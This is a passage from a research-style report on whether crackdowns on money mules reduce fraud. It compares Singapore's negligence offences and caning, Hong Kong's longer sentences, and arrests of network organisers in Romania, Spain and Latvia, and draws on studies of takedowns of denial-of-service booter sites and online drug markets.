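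The model treats all 10,000 people removed as still active, which tends to overstate the crackdown's effect. If half had already stopped by the time police reached them, only 5,000 removals would count, and the stock without replacement would be 47,500.

The exit rate determines how long a single sweep keeps the number of mules down. If the authorities removed 10,000 mules at once and then did nothing more, the stock would drop from 50,000 to 40,000. Even if recruiters did not speed up, the shortfall would shrink to about 3,700 after six months and 1,400 after a year.

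Mules in the British interviews typically lasted less than a month, which suggests an exit rate of 12 or more a year. At a rate of 12, only about 5 per cent of the shortfall would remain after three months. The yearly national figures could easily miss such a brief dip, so some sweeps may have reduced supply for a few weeks. But the figures make a large and lasting reduction unlikely, unless growth in fraud or better detection hid it.

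Fewer people would have to become mules for there to be a lasting reduction in supply. In 2024, eight years after Europol and its partners began their publicity campaigns, the Dutch Banking Association found that seven in ten young people did not know how likely mules were to get caught.

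## Harsher penalties for mules in Singapore and Hong Kong

The sweeps in Europe and the United States may have had so little visible effect because few mules faced serious punishment. Singapore and Hong Kong offer a rough test of that idea. The European Banking Federation listed both as participants in EMMA's 2022 edition, and both have since imposed heavier penalties on people who hand over their accounts. Reported scams later fell sharply in Singapore and slightly in Hong Kong, but there is little evidence that scammers in either place ran short of accounts.

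### How Singapore made carelessness a crime

Singapore's prosecutors, like those in the US, at first found it hard to bring cases against mules. *Tougher laws mean money mules can't claim ignorance* reports that police investigated more than 19,000 mules from 2020 to 2022, but prosecutors took fewer than 250 to court. That is about 1.3 per cent, close to the share of mules charged in the US campaigns. According to Shufti Pro's *Singapore plans to amend laws to arrest money mules facilitating scams*, K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament that the problem was the difficulty of proving laundering offences, not the penalties.

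Parliament therefore created new offences on 9 May 2023, which took effect on 8 February 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Amendments to the Computer Misuse Act* (2024). Prosecutors no longer have to show that a mule knew the money was criminal. The Singapore Police Force's *CDSA and CMA Bill Amendments* explains that people commit rash money laundering if they have some suspicion about a transaction but go ahead without further enquiries. They commit negligent money laundering if they ignore warning signs that an ordinary, reasonable person would have noticed.

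A third offence covers people who hand over an account without taking reasonable steps to find out why the other person wants it. Someone who lends an account to a stranger without asking questions can no longer escape conviction by claiming they assumed the stranger ran a business. Parliament also made it a crime to facilitate an offence by giving away login details for Singpass, the national digital identity.

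On 21 August 2024 a panel of judges and officials recommended prison as the normal sentence. The Sentencing Advisory Panel's *Guidelines for Scams-Related Offences* gives these starting points for a first offender who hands over one existing account, seeks no gain and is convicted after a trial:

| State of mind | Starting sentence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Took no reasonable steps to learn the purpose | 6 months | 3 years |
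| Negligent | 6 months | 3 years |
| Rash | 12 months | 5 years |
| Knew, or had reason to believe, that it would help someone keep criminal proceeds | 18 months | 10 years |

The guidelines do not bind judges. They recommend a longer sentence for mules who wanted payment, opened a new account for the purpose or had already been warned by a bank or the police that someone was misusing their account. If S$100,000 or more passed through the account, the panel suggests adding at least a quarter to the sentence, even if the mule did not know the amount. An early guilty plea can reduce the total by up to 30 per cent. In one of the panel's examples, a person opens an account and hands it over for S$1,000. The sentence is nine months after a trial or about six with an early plea, plus a fine that takes back the S$1,000.

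Prosecutors charged 230 mules under the guidelines between August 2024 and March 2025, and all the adult offenders went to jail, according to The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025). One of them, a 23-year-old involved in a scam that cost a 60-year-old man S$300,000, received 19 months and two weeks in jail. A first-time mule in the US campaigns would most likely have received a letter.

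### Caning from December 2025

Parliament raised the penalties again in November 2025. Caning for scam offences began on 30 December, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025). Scammers and people who join or recruit for scam syndicates must receive 6 to 24 strokes. For mules, caning is discretionary, with a maximum of 12 strokes.

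A mule can qualify by intending or knowing that an account, SIM card or Singpass login will help a scam. A mule who did not know about a scam can also qualify if someone used the item in one, the mule knew or had reasonable grounds to believe that it would be used in some crime, and the mule failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its use in a scam. For SIM cards and Singpass logins, defendants have to prove that they took such steps.

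Sim Ann, a senior minister of state for home affairs, argued for caning in a speech published as *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2025). She said scammers would find it much harder to operate if the authorities could cut off their supply of accounts, SIM cards and logins. By mid-2026, courts had ordered one to three strokes when they imposed caning, along with an average of 26 months in prison. These offenders were presumably all mules, because the minimum for a scammer is six strokes. The police did not say how many offenders received these sentences.

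### What happened to scams in Singapore

The table draws on the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), and on figures for early 2025 that Sim gave parliament. The counts of people investigated and charged include scammers as well as mules. A dash means these sources contain no figure.

| Period | Change in force | Scam cases | Losses | People investigated | People charged |
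|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 23,933 | S$632m | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 31,728 | S$661m | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 46,563 | S$652m | – | – |
| 2024 | New offences, sentencing guidelines | 51,501 | S$1,112m | – | – |
| 2025 | Account restrictions from October | 37,308 | S$913m | over 7,000 | over 940 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | – | 19,644 | S$500m | over 3,500 | over 500 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Caning | 16,821 | S$411m | over 2,900 | at least 470 |

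The police investigated only slightly more people in 2025 than in an average year from 2020 to 2022, but charged about 13 per cent of those investigated in 2025. Even if the earlier count left out some scammers, the chance of prosecution was clearly several times higher than before.

Scam cases fell by 28 per cent in 2025, the first full year after the guidelines. Losses fell by 18 per cent, but four cases had accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Excluding those four cases, losses rose by about 4 per cent in 2025, though 2025 probably had some unusually large cases too.

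Scam losses also grew more slowly in Singapore than in the wider region. Goh Pei Ming, another minister, cited a United Nations estimate in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) that losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Singapore's rose by 40 per cent. Something in its approach probably worked, but punishing mules was only one part of it.

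In June 2024, between the new offences and the guidelines, the government imposed anti-scam rules on several large online platforms. Cases that began on these platforms fell by 36.5 per cent in 2025, which the police took as a sign that the rules worked. Shopping scams alone accounted for about a third of the total fall in cases. If a shortage of mule accounts had been the main cause of the fall, scams that involve large payments should have fallen too. Instead, cases in which scammers posed as government officials more than doubled in 2025, and the losses from them rose by 61 per cent to S$243 million. Those losses fell in early 2026, but losses from fraudulent business emails nearly tripled.

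It is too early to judge caning, although the first figures don't suggest a large effect. The second half of 2025 had about 17,700 cases and S$413 million in losses, calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year totals. The next six months, when caning was in force, had 16,800 cases and S$411 million in losses. The comparison is rough because the police revise their figures, but most of the year-on-year fall they announced for early 2026 had happened before caning began.

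### Whether Singapore's scammers ran short of accounts

In early 2025, David Chew, who headed the police department for commercial crime, said scammers were moving to cryptocurrency because they knew that "sooner or later, bank accounts will dry up", according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*. But cryptocurrency's share of scam losses fell from 23 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 16 per cent a year later. The police credited a new team that traces cryptocurrency, along with public warnings.

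Other changes fit the idea of displacement better. In 2025 scammers began asking victims to send money to accounts with payment apps such as YouTrip. They also persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over in at least 131 cases, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). By 2026 the police were warning about luxury watches as well. Gold is harder to trace and does not pass through a bank that might freeze it, but someone still has to collect it, so these scams use mules as couriers instead of account holders.

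It is unclear whether scammers switched to foreign account holders. The police wrote in February 2026 that syndicates worked through "local mules" and in August that they used "local and foreign mules", but neither report gave a breakdown by nationality.

Two other figures suggest that accounts remained available. The police investigated about 18 people for every 100 scam cases in early 2025 and 17 a year later, so the number of suspects fell roughly in line with the number of scams. In a trial, the police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

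### Longer sentences in Hong Kong

Hong Kong focused on lengthening sentences. Prosecutors charge holders of mule accounts, known locally as "stooge accounts", with dealing with money they knew or believed came from crime. Prosecutors can then ask for a longer sentence under section 27 of the Organized and Serious Crimes Ordinance, for example if the offence has become common.

More than 260 people received longer sentences this way between October 2023 and October 2025, according to The Standard's *Food delivery worker jailed 44 months for laundering HK$8.41m through stooge accounts*. The delivery worker's 44 months included a 25 per cent increase, or about nine months. In Hong Kong District Court's *HKSAR v. Wu Jing* (2026), Wu pleaded guilty to laundering HK$1.81 million and received 28 months, about five of them from a 20 per cent increase. The court sentenced him 14 months after the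 last transfers, whereas it took four years to indict Serena Lieu in California.

Few mules received these increases. Hong Kong police arrested nearly 10,000 people over fraud in 2024, and 73 per cent were account holders, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police smash cross-border syndicate laundered HK$118 million*. That is about 7,300 account holders, compared with about 130 increased sentences a year. Other mules went to prison without an increase, and many cases from 2024 may still have been in progress, but someone considering selling an account faced a low chance of an increased sentence.

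The 2022 and 2023 figures below are calculated from percentage changes in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong logs 11.7% rise in scams*. The 2025 figures come from the Hong Kong Police Force's *Hong Kong Police Review 2025* and the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*.

| Year | Scam cases | Losses | Arrests for scams and laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 27,900 | – | – |
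| 2023 | about 39,800 | – | about 8,800 |
| 2024 | 44,480 | HK$9.2bn | over 10,000 |
| 2025 | 43,212 | HK$8.1bn | – |

Scams kept rising in 2024, the first full year of longer sentences, then fell by about 3 per cent in 2025. Police recorded 4,319 money laundering cases in the first half of 2025, up 28 per cent on a year earlier, according to The Standard's *HK sees 30pc surge in money laundering cases*. The increase may reflect more police work as well as more laundering.

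The Hong Kong Government counted 6,047 stooge accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 5,781 in the fourth, figures that come close to measuring supply. The fall is encouraging because banks were sharing much more information by then, which would normally push the count up. But it covers a single quarter, and 5,781 is still more than 60 accounts a day. Scammers could also still use many accounts at once. The Standard's *Dummy account holder gets enhanced four-year jail term over HK$11.6m money laundering* describes a case in which they spread one victim's HK$29 million across 19 accounts.

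### Whether the western sweeps were too mild

The measures that only made punishment heavier, Hong Kong's longer sentences and the first months of caning in Singapore, do not seem to have had a clear effect. They should have had one if the western campaigns failed mainly because their punishments were too light. The large fall in Singapore followed reforms that also made mules much easier to convict. This fits the view that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, but the evidence is thin because the platform rules arrived at about the same time.

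Copying Singapore would take prosecutors a great deal of work. If the US Justice Department had charged 13 per cent of the mules in its 2023 campaign, it would have had more than 500 defendants instead of about 25. It would probably also have needed a new offence that did not depend on what the mule knew.

Singapore's government has not published a test of its penalties. When parliament debated the 2023 law, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim supported it but said that "only time will tell" whether it would disrupt syndicates (*On the Computer Misuse Act*). Two years later, Lim asked why the ministry wanted to go further. Sim replied that the ministry had needed time to examine how well the new offences deterred people, but did not say what it had found.

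### Young, poor and deceived mules

Cai Yinzhou, another MP, objected that mules often come from vulnerable backgrounds and help scammers because they need money. Sim answered that hardship could not justify a crime that might take victims' savings and harm their health. The sentencing panel similarly advised judges to disregard financial need except in the most extreme circumstances.

Other members asked about young people and people with intellectual disabilities. Sim said that courts could give lighter sentences because of youth or intellectual disability, and that schools warned pupils about muling. But the panel recommends custody even for offenders under 21, unless a youth court handles the case. Some MPs wanted the government to be harsher. Foo Cexiang suggested mandatory caning for mules, which Sim rejected because some mules are much more to blame than others.

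Sim also assured parliament that the law does not punish "genuine victims" deceived by scammers. The negligence test makes that less certain, because a woman who forwards money for an online fiancé may sincerely believe his story, but a court could decide that a reasonable person would not have. The panel also gives almost no credit to mules who were scam victims themselves and hoped to recover their losses.

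According to Legal Wires, a defendant in Singapore's High Court who had collected cash for a syndicate argued that long sentences for runners do not stop syndicates, which can replace the runners. His argument applies less to Singapore's newer restrictions, which limit what known mules can do whether or not prison deters others. Since October 2025 the authorities have been able to block mules from using online banking, cards and cash machines, and from taking out new phone lines. By June 2026 they had restricted 1,423 money mules.

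Goh defended these restrictions with the case of a woman who received a conditional warning in 2024 for lending out her bank account. She then let others use her accounts at two more banks, and one of those accounts received S$8,000 from another scam victim. Under a bill that parliament debated in September 2026, police could order such restrictions for up to three years, though first-time mules would generally face one year.

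MPs worried that people would be unable to receive wages or pay rent. Goh replied that they could still bank in person and receive their salaries, and that from October 2026 local banks would offer a basic account to nearly every citizen or permanent resident whose account they had closed. This offer does not cover migrant workers on temporary permits.

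## Arresting the organisers of mule networks

If syndicates can replace every runner who goes to prison, as the defendant in Singapore argued, police may do more good by arresting the people who find the replacements. Anton Moiseienko, the RUSI analyst, thought in 2019 that recruiters were a better target but harder to reach. Three recent cases suggest that he was right about how hard they are to reach. Police acted against one network seven years after its frauds began and pursued the leaders of another to Portugal and Panama. In the third case they arrested mules and couriers, but apparently none of the people who had hired them. It is still unclear whether the first two operations reduced the supply of mules.

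### Romanian mules with British accounts

The Romanian group made its money mainly by posing as real companies and emailing their customers false invoices with the group's own account details. By April 2025 investigators had identified 113 victims, many of them in Britain, and estimated the group's profit at €3 million or more, according to Eurojust.

The group needed British accounts, just as the gangs that robbed Dutch customers needed Dutch ones. It recruited hundreds of mules and sent them to Britain to open accounts. Members also laundered some of the money from Romania, using forged British residence documents. The group then moved the money to other countries, disguised it as payments to British companies or spent it on jewellery and other luxuries.

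The frauds dated from 2018, and Romanian authorities began investigating in 2020. Because so much of the evidence was in Britain, they worked through a joint investigation team, which lets investigators from several countries share evidence without a formal request for each item. On 9 April 2025 British police arrested seven people and searched five houses. Romanian authorities searched 31 places, froze several properties and took "preventative measures" against 13 suspects. In Romanian law these range from regular police check-ins to custody, so some of the 13 may have stayed free.

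Eurojust did not say how many of these 20 people were organisers, and some of those arrested in Britain may have been mules. Eurojust published its statement the day after the raids, while the investigation was continuing, so it could not say whether anyone had started recruiting again.

### Spain's visiting front men

The Spanish network used fewer mules and moved far more money. In July 2026, police announced that they had arrested four people and identified 67 foreign front men and about 800 bank accounts, according to Euronews' *Desarticulada en España una red que estafó 140 millones online* (2026). The frauds included fake investment platforms, false invoices and emails impersonating a company's chief executive.

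Newsroom Panama's *Panama Arrests Ringleader of Multi-Million Dollar Fraud that Rocked Europe* (2026) reports that none of the 67 front men lived in Spain. The group had brought many of them there from other European countries to set up companies and open accounts. It created 120 companies, though SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) describes these as business accounts.

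The front men apparently had little to do once the accounts were open. Police seized 15 computers and more than 170 smartphones, which they believe the group used to make thousands of transfers. A warning letter to a front man who had already gone home would have achieved very little, because the organisers could keep using the accounts without him. In a network like this, the organisers are a much better target than the front men.

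Police traced €94 million through the network and linked €61 million to its frauds against companies in 2024. These add up to more than the announced total of €140 million, so they presumably overlap. The €94 million alone is about €1.4 million per front man. That is similar to the $1.7 million average for the mules the FBI singled out in 2018 for moving large sums, and more than a hundred times what the Romanian group made per mule if it used 300.

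The investigation began when police noticed nine people and 19 companies whose business looked legitimate but showed signs of laundering. Police worked from there towards the managers. The main suspect moved to Porto in February 2026, and Spanish and Portuguese authorities used European arrest warrants against the suspect and a partner. EU countries must normally carry out these warrants for one another, but the group's financial manager had left for Panama, which is outside that system. With help from Interpol, police arrested him there and found a fully equipped office in his home. The article's headline calls him the ringleader, but its text describes him as the financial manager.

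The network was active in 2024, so it ran for at least a year and a half, but the published accounts do not include a starting date. Authorities froze €3 million, about 2 per cent of what the group allegedly stole.

Spanish police believe that arresting the main operators effectively dismantled the network, but that may be optimistic. The group also had "mule shepherds", mid-level managers who handled the finances from Barcelona, Girona and Tarragona. Only one of the four arrests took place in Spain, so some of the people who knew how to run the front men may still be free. Police said they were looking for other members.

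### A Latvian courier who never met the employer

Latvian police were less successful at reaching organisers. They arrested 11 suspected mules and couriers in October 2026, some of them under 18, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster LSM. The 11 do not seem to have worked for a single network, and the report does not mention the arrest of an organiser.

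One of them was a courier born in 1959, whom police detained on 14 October. Police said an organised group had hired him to collect cash from victims and take it to addresses supplied by one of its members. He also carried money out of Latvia. He told police that he had been offered a job with a foreign company and had never met the employer. He received instructions by phone or messaging app.

The victims had apparently put money into a fake investment platform in July, after seeing advertisements with AI-generated videos of public officials. If so, the scheme had been running for about three months when police caught the courier. It is not yet known whether the group has replaced him.

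The courier may have been lying about how much he knew, but even one who wanted to help the police could not have described an employer he had never seen. The employer could be in any country, and could in principle be an AI agent.

Organisers who hire remotely still leave evidence. A courier's phone contains numbers and messages, and someone has to be at the address to take the cash. US investigators reached Thakkar, the alleged coordinator, through three couriers. Arresting mules can therefore be a first step towards arresting organisers if detectives have time to follow the leads. They may not have much time during a sweep that has to process thousands of mules in three months.

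Latvian police have broken up larger groups. In 2022 they acted against an organisation that used more than 90 mules to launder money for others (Houlihan, 2022, *Latvian authorities bust major money laundering ring using money mules*). A bank had noticed a pattern of fraud across several customers' accounts earlier that year, so the case took months instead of years. The Latvian Ministry of the Interior described an earlier case, the detention of a group that included six Latvian citizens and had laundered at least €4.5 million. Latvian police worked on that case with the FBI, Portuguese authorities and Europol.

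### How many mules each organiser runs

In another Spanish case, police arrested 64 people in a network that had taken more than €4 million from companies, according to *Spanish National Police dismantle BEC fraud organisation*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE). Police identified only three of them as leaders of the organisation in Spain, the Ibiza news site Noudiari reported.

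| Network | Mules | Possible organisers | Mules per organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania and Britain, 2025 | hundreds | 20 suspects | at least 10 |
| Spain, July 2026 | 67 | 4 arrested | about 17 |
| Spain, run from Nigeria | up to 61 | 3 leaders in Spain | up to 20 |

These ratios are rough. If some of the 20 suspects in the Romanian case were mules, each organiser there ran more mules than the table shows. The Spanish figure from July 2026 is probably too high, because it leaves out any shepherds police have not arrested. The third network also had organisers in Nigeria.

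EMMA's ratio was higher, at about 39 identified mules per identified recruiter in 2022, based on the totals in OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules* (2022). Recruiters are harder to find than mules, so the true ratio across Europe was probably lower. Even ten mules per organiser would make organisers attractive targets if police could arrest them as easily as mules.

### Organisers in other countries

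Police usually can't arrest the organisers of mule networks. All 64 arrests in one network run from Nigeria took place in Spain, while the people who carried out the attacks and received the money were in Nigeria. Police captured the network's whole leadership in Spain, but the organisers in Nigeria could in principle appoint new leaders there.

Tracing the money does not always lead to arrests either. *La Guardia Civil destapa en Palencia una red internacional de estafas* (González, 2026) reports that Spain's Civil Guard traced more than 5,600 transfers through eight jurisdictions in a case of fake cryptocurrency investments. The officers found where the money had gone and identified six suspects, all of whom were wanted on international arrest warrants when the case became public in August 2026. The report still described the network as broken up, even though suspects who are at large can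 recruit new mules.

The July 2026 case went better partly because its leaders had lived in Spain and left late. Portugal had to act on a European warrant, and Panama cooperated. An organiser who has always worked from a country that does not cooperate would be much harder to arrest. Police could still arrest the local managers and seize the accounts and phones that such a person depends on, but that may be the most they can achieve.

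### What an organiser's arrest is worth

Arresting an organiser disrupts a network more the longer it takes someone else to step in. As an invented example, suppose an organiser runs 20 mules at a time and each lasts a month. If police arrest one mule halfway through the month, the network loses two weeks' use of one person's accounts. If they arrest the organiser and nobody takes over for three months, the network loses the equivalent of 60 months' use of one person's accounts, as much as from 120 mule arrests. If a deputy takes over within a week, the loss equals only about ten mule arrests.

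Long investigations can reduce this advantage. The Romanian group was still under investigation five years after the authorities opened the case. To avoid alerting the leaders before identifying them, police may have to leave some mule accounts open, and more victims can lose money in the meantime.

On the other hand, organisers who stay free can adapt their methods. In April 2026 Spanish police announced 12 arrests after a two-year investigation into a group that had opened bank accounts with the stolen personal data of Spanish citizens. The group later switched to recruiting Ukrainian women who had fled the war, according to Spain in English's *12 arrested in Spain over €4.75m scheme exploiting vulnerable Ukrainian women* (2026). If police had arrested only the women, the organisers could have switched methods again.

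Some organisers run mules as a service for other criminals. In May 2024 police in several countries raided two mule-recruiting networks that worked for a gang of cryptocurrency scammers, and detained 11 suspects and the alleged mastermind of the laundering. According to Protos' *Europol raids money mules who laundered $10M for crypto scammers*, police said the gang did not know how to launder the money itself. Losing specialists should badly hurt a gang that depends on them, but this one was already using two networks, and if police had raided only one, it could have sent more of its money through the other.

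Arresting organisers probably does the least damage to very large organisations. Spanish police arrested 34 people linked to Black Axe, a criminal network founded in 1977 that may have more than 30,000 members, and courts put four key suspects in pretrial detention. ThaiCERT's *Spain Dismantles Cybercrime Network, Arrests 34 Suspects Linked to Black Axe* (2026) noted that the organisation had kept expanding despite earlier crackdowns in South Africa and the United States. By contrast, the network that Spanish police broke up in July seems to have depended on a handful of managers.

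Other Spanish groups were still using mules after the July arrests became public. In September police arrested 44 people over a fraud that involved fake tickets and had 146 victims, and searched properties in places including Barcelona and Tarragona (3CatInfo's *Entrades falses i una xarxa de "mules bancàries"* (2026)). In October they arrested nine more people, including an alleged recruiter, over the laundering of €3 million from online wine scams, according to Europa Press' *Desarticulan una red liderada desde Cantabria que blanqueó 3 millones de euros* (2026). Nothing published links either group to the July network. Both may have recruited their mules before July, so their arrests do not show that the earlier operation failed, only that it did not remove every organiser in the country.

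The Romanian, Spanish and Latvian cases cannot prove that arresting organisers works better than arresting mules. Police choose which cases to publicise and usually announce them within days of the arrests, before a network has had time to recover. They are less likely to announce an investigation that fails to identify the leaders. The three cases also involved different frauds, countries and amounts of money, so even if one network recovered faster than another, the reason might have nothing to do with whom police arrested.

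Messages on the phones police seized in Spain could show how many front men the group recruited each month, what it paid them and how long it took to replace one. Banks could then count how many new companies and accounts with the same pattern appeared after July 2026, and compare that with the number opened by similar networks whose organisers are still free.

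## What repeated crackdowns did to other online crime services

Nobody has measured how long recruiters take to recover from a mule sweep, but researchers have measured recovery from crackdowns on other crimes, including two kinds of online crime.

In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden and usually publicised increases in the policing of an offence. Offending fell at first in 15 of them, an effect known as initial deterrence. Only two had long-term effects. In most of the longer crackdowns the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even while the police kept up their patrols or increased the penalties. Police tend to ease off after a while, and offenders gradually learn they are less likely to be caught than they had feared.

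Offenders can also take time to notice that a crackdown has ended. Five of the studies had data from after the crackdown, and all five found residual deterrence, meaning that offending stayed lower after the crackdown ended. In two cases, this effect lasted longer than the crackdown had. Sherman therefore suggested that police keep crackdowns short and change targets often, so that they move on before the effect fades and offenders can't predict the next target. He presented this as a hypothesis and proposed an experiment to test it.

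The mule sweeps mostly took place at the same time each year, which largely went against this advice. EMMA also announced its results, so anyone following the news could tell that the sweep was over.

However, predictable timing probably matters less for mules than for drunk drivers, because police can use a bank record from March to find a mule in October, whereas a driver can avoid a checkpoint by staying at home that night. Most mules also stop too soon to learn when the crackdowns happen. Recruiters could learn the timing and pause each autumn, but there is no published evidence that they did.

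### Websites that sell attacks

The best measurements are of crackdowns on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A customer pays perhaps $10 to $20 a month and enters a target, such as an opponent's internet connection during an online game. The booter floods the target with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers who believe this is legal.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of policing this market. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers, forging the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers recorded these requests on a network of decoy servers that did not forward the traffic. They also collected the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their websites, and tested them for signs that they were made up.

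They then modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend, the time of year and the changing date of Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. Five periods fell significantly below what the model predicted, and each began near a known event:

| Date | Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | The forum HackForums closed its booter marketplace | 30% | 13 weeks |
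| Dec 2017 | A British court sentenced a teenager over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Apr 2018 | Police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Oct 2018 | A US court sentenced an author of the attack software Mirai | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Dec 2018 | The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

The two longest-lasting effects followed events that made booters harder to find. HackForums had been the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them, but its owner closed its booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. The FBI's operation in December 2018 shut two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

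The Mirai sentence seems to have had the largest effect, but other events that autumn may have contributed, and the fall in attacks was not significant in Russia, France or the Netherlands. None of the five falls was linked to the two-year sentence another British teenager received in April 2017 for running a booter that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

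The researchers looked for falls first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to attribute a fall to the police when they had nothing to do with it. The durations also depend partly on judgement about when a fall ended.

One operation in the period, in December 2016, closely resembled a mule sweep. Police in 13 countries acted against booters' customers, arresting 34 people and interviewing and cautioning 101. This came during the 13-week decline that followed the HackForums closure, so its effect can't be isolated. British police had also made about 50 "cease and desist" visits to people registered with a booter in 2015, but those came before the period the researchers modelled. The study therefore does not estimate the effect of the two measures most like those used against mules.

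### Warnings shown to people searching for booters

Advertising worked better, at least in Britain. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning to people in the UK who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to about zero during the campaign, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the advertisements stopped.

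The evidence that the advertisements stopped the growth of attacks across a whole country rests mainly on a comparison between two countries. If they did, it would be a remarkable result for a campaign that cost only a few thousand pounds. In January 2018 Google showed the warning about 12,700 times and people clicked on it 517 times, which is not many for such a large effect, though the warning may have put off some people who didn't click.

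Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) ran a stronger test in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. They studied seven later campaigns in six European countries, using about two million attacks recorded by the same network of decoy servers. For each campaign, they compared the change in attacks with the change in similar countries that had no advertisements. The results were mixed, and they judged the campaigns "not clearly effective" in the short term. The British result may have been real, but police could not reliably repeat it.

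### Half the market seized in a day

In a much larger takedown on 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 addresses, mostly from booters that had come back after the December seizures.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both waves with four sets of attack records: two from networks of decoy servers, one of alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and one of the booters' own totals. They found that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave, but that the fall lasted at most about six weeks. They found no clear effect from the second wave.

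The estimates from the four datasets vary more than that range suggests. Attacks fell by an estimated 39 per cent in the data from one network of decoy servers, 43 per cent in the data from the other, 16 per cent for the type of attack in NETSCOUT's records that booters commonly use, and 13 per cent in the booters' own totals. These percentages come from the models' coefficients. In this type of model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, so the first network's coefficient of −0.499 multiplies it by about 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent.

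The takedown's effect is hard to separate from that of Christmas. Police usually act just before the holidays because attacks tend to increase then, but in some years attacks fall. For the first network, the estimated fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, was 37 per cent, almost as large as the 39 per cent after the takedown a year later. NETSCOUT's records show a similar pattern, though the other two datasets do not. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the takedown achieved. The effect of mule sweeps held every autumn would also be hard to separate from seasonal changes in fraud.

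Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. They usually came back at an address that closely resembled the old one. The other 23 did not return, although police had arrested only seven people. One operator offered the booter's code for sale, and another wrote that the income was too risky. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back.

The first wave may have removed the less committed operators and left those who knew how to recover. But the second wave was much smaller, so its failure does not prove that crackdowns become less effective when repeated.

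Booters that came back after being seized lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, yet the total number of attacks recovered within weeks. Customers must have found other booters or other ways to attack. About a quarter of the internet addresses recorded at the seized sites appeared at more than one, so many customers already knew where else to go. The National Crime Agency had set up fake booters to catch and warn customers looking for a replacement, but these were mostly inactive after about a week.

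Both studies support Sherman's case for short crackdowns, since a one-day seizure could reduce attacks for weeks. Vu and colleagues say attacks also took about six weeks to recover in 2018, although Collier and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, had estimated ten weeks or more.

Suppose that a mule sweep also deterred muling for six weeks after it ended. A single three-month sweep would then reduce muling for about 19 weeks, even if its effect never faded while it was running. Four one-week sweeps at irregular times would reduce it for 28 weeks, with less than a third of the enforcement time. This calculation assumes that every sweep works as well as the first. The results of the second wave against booters give some reason to doubt that.

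The authorities have continued to act against booters. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter with more than 550,000 users that had already lost one address in 2022, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that the number of attacks may be falling, partly because of policing, but that attacks are becoming more intense. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a commentary on the study of the two waves, argued that police should aim to keep the market unstable, because they probably cannot eliminate it, and that it would be a success if only committed criminals still used booters.

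### Drug markets after Operation Onymous

Online drug markets have thousands of sellers, so in this respect they resemble mule networks more than booters do. In November 2014, police in 16 European countries and the United States closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets, three of which the police shut. They used copies of the markets' pages from 41 weeks before or during the operation and 21 weeks after it, and estimated sales from the number of customer reviews.

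Sales fell for about two months, even on the two markets that police had not touched, then rose well above their previous level. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni concluded that the deterrent effect lasted one or two months. Sellers may have recovered slightly more slowly, since the number of active dealers approached its October peak only at the end of the period, in March 2015. The copies of the sites were incomplete, so the researchers could not run the kind of statistical test used for booters.

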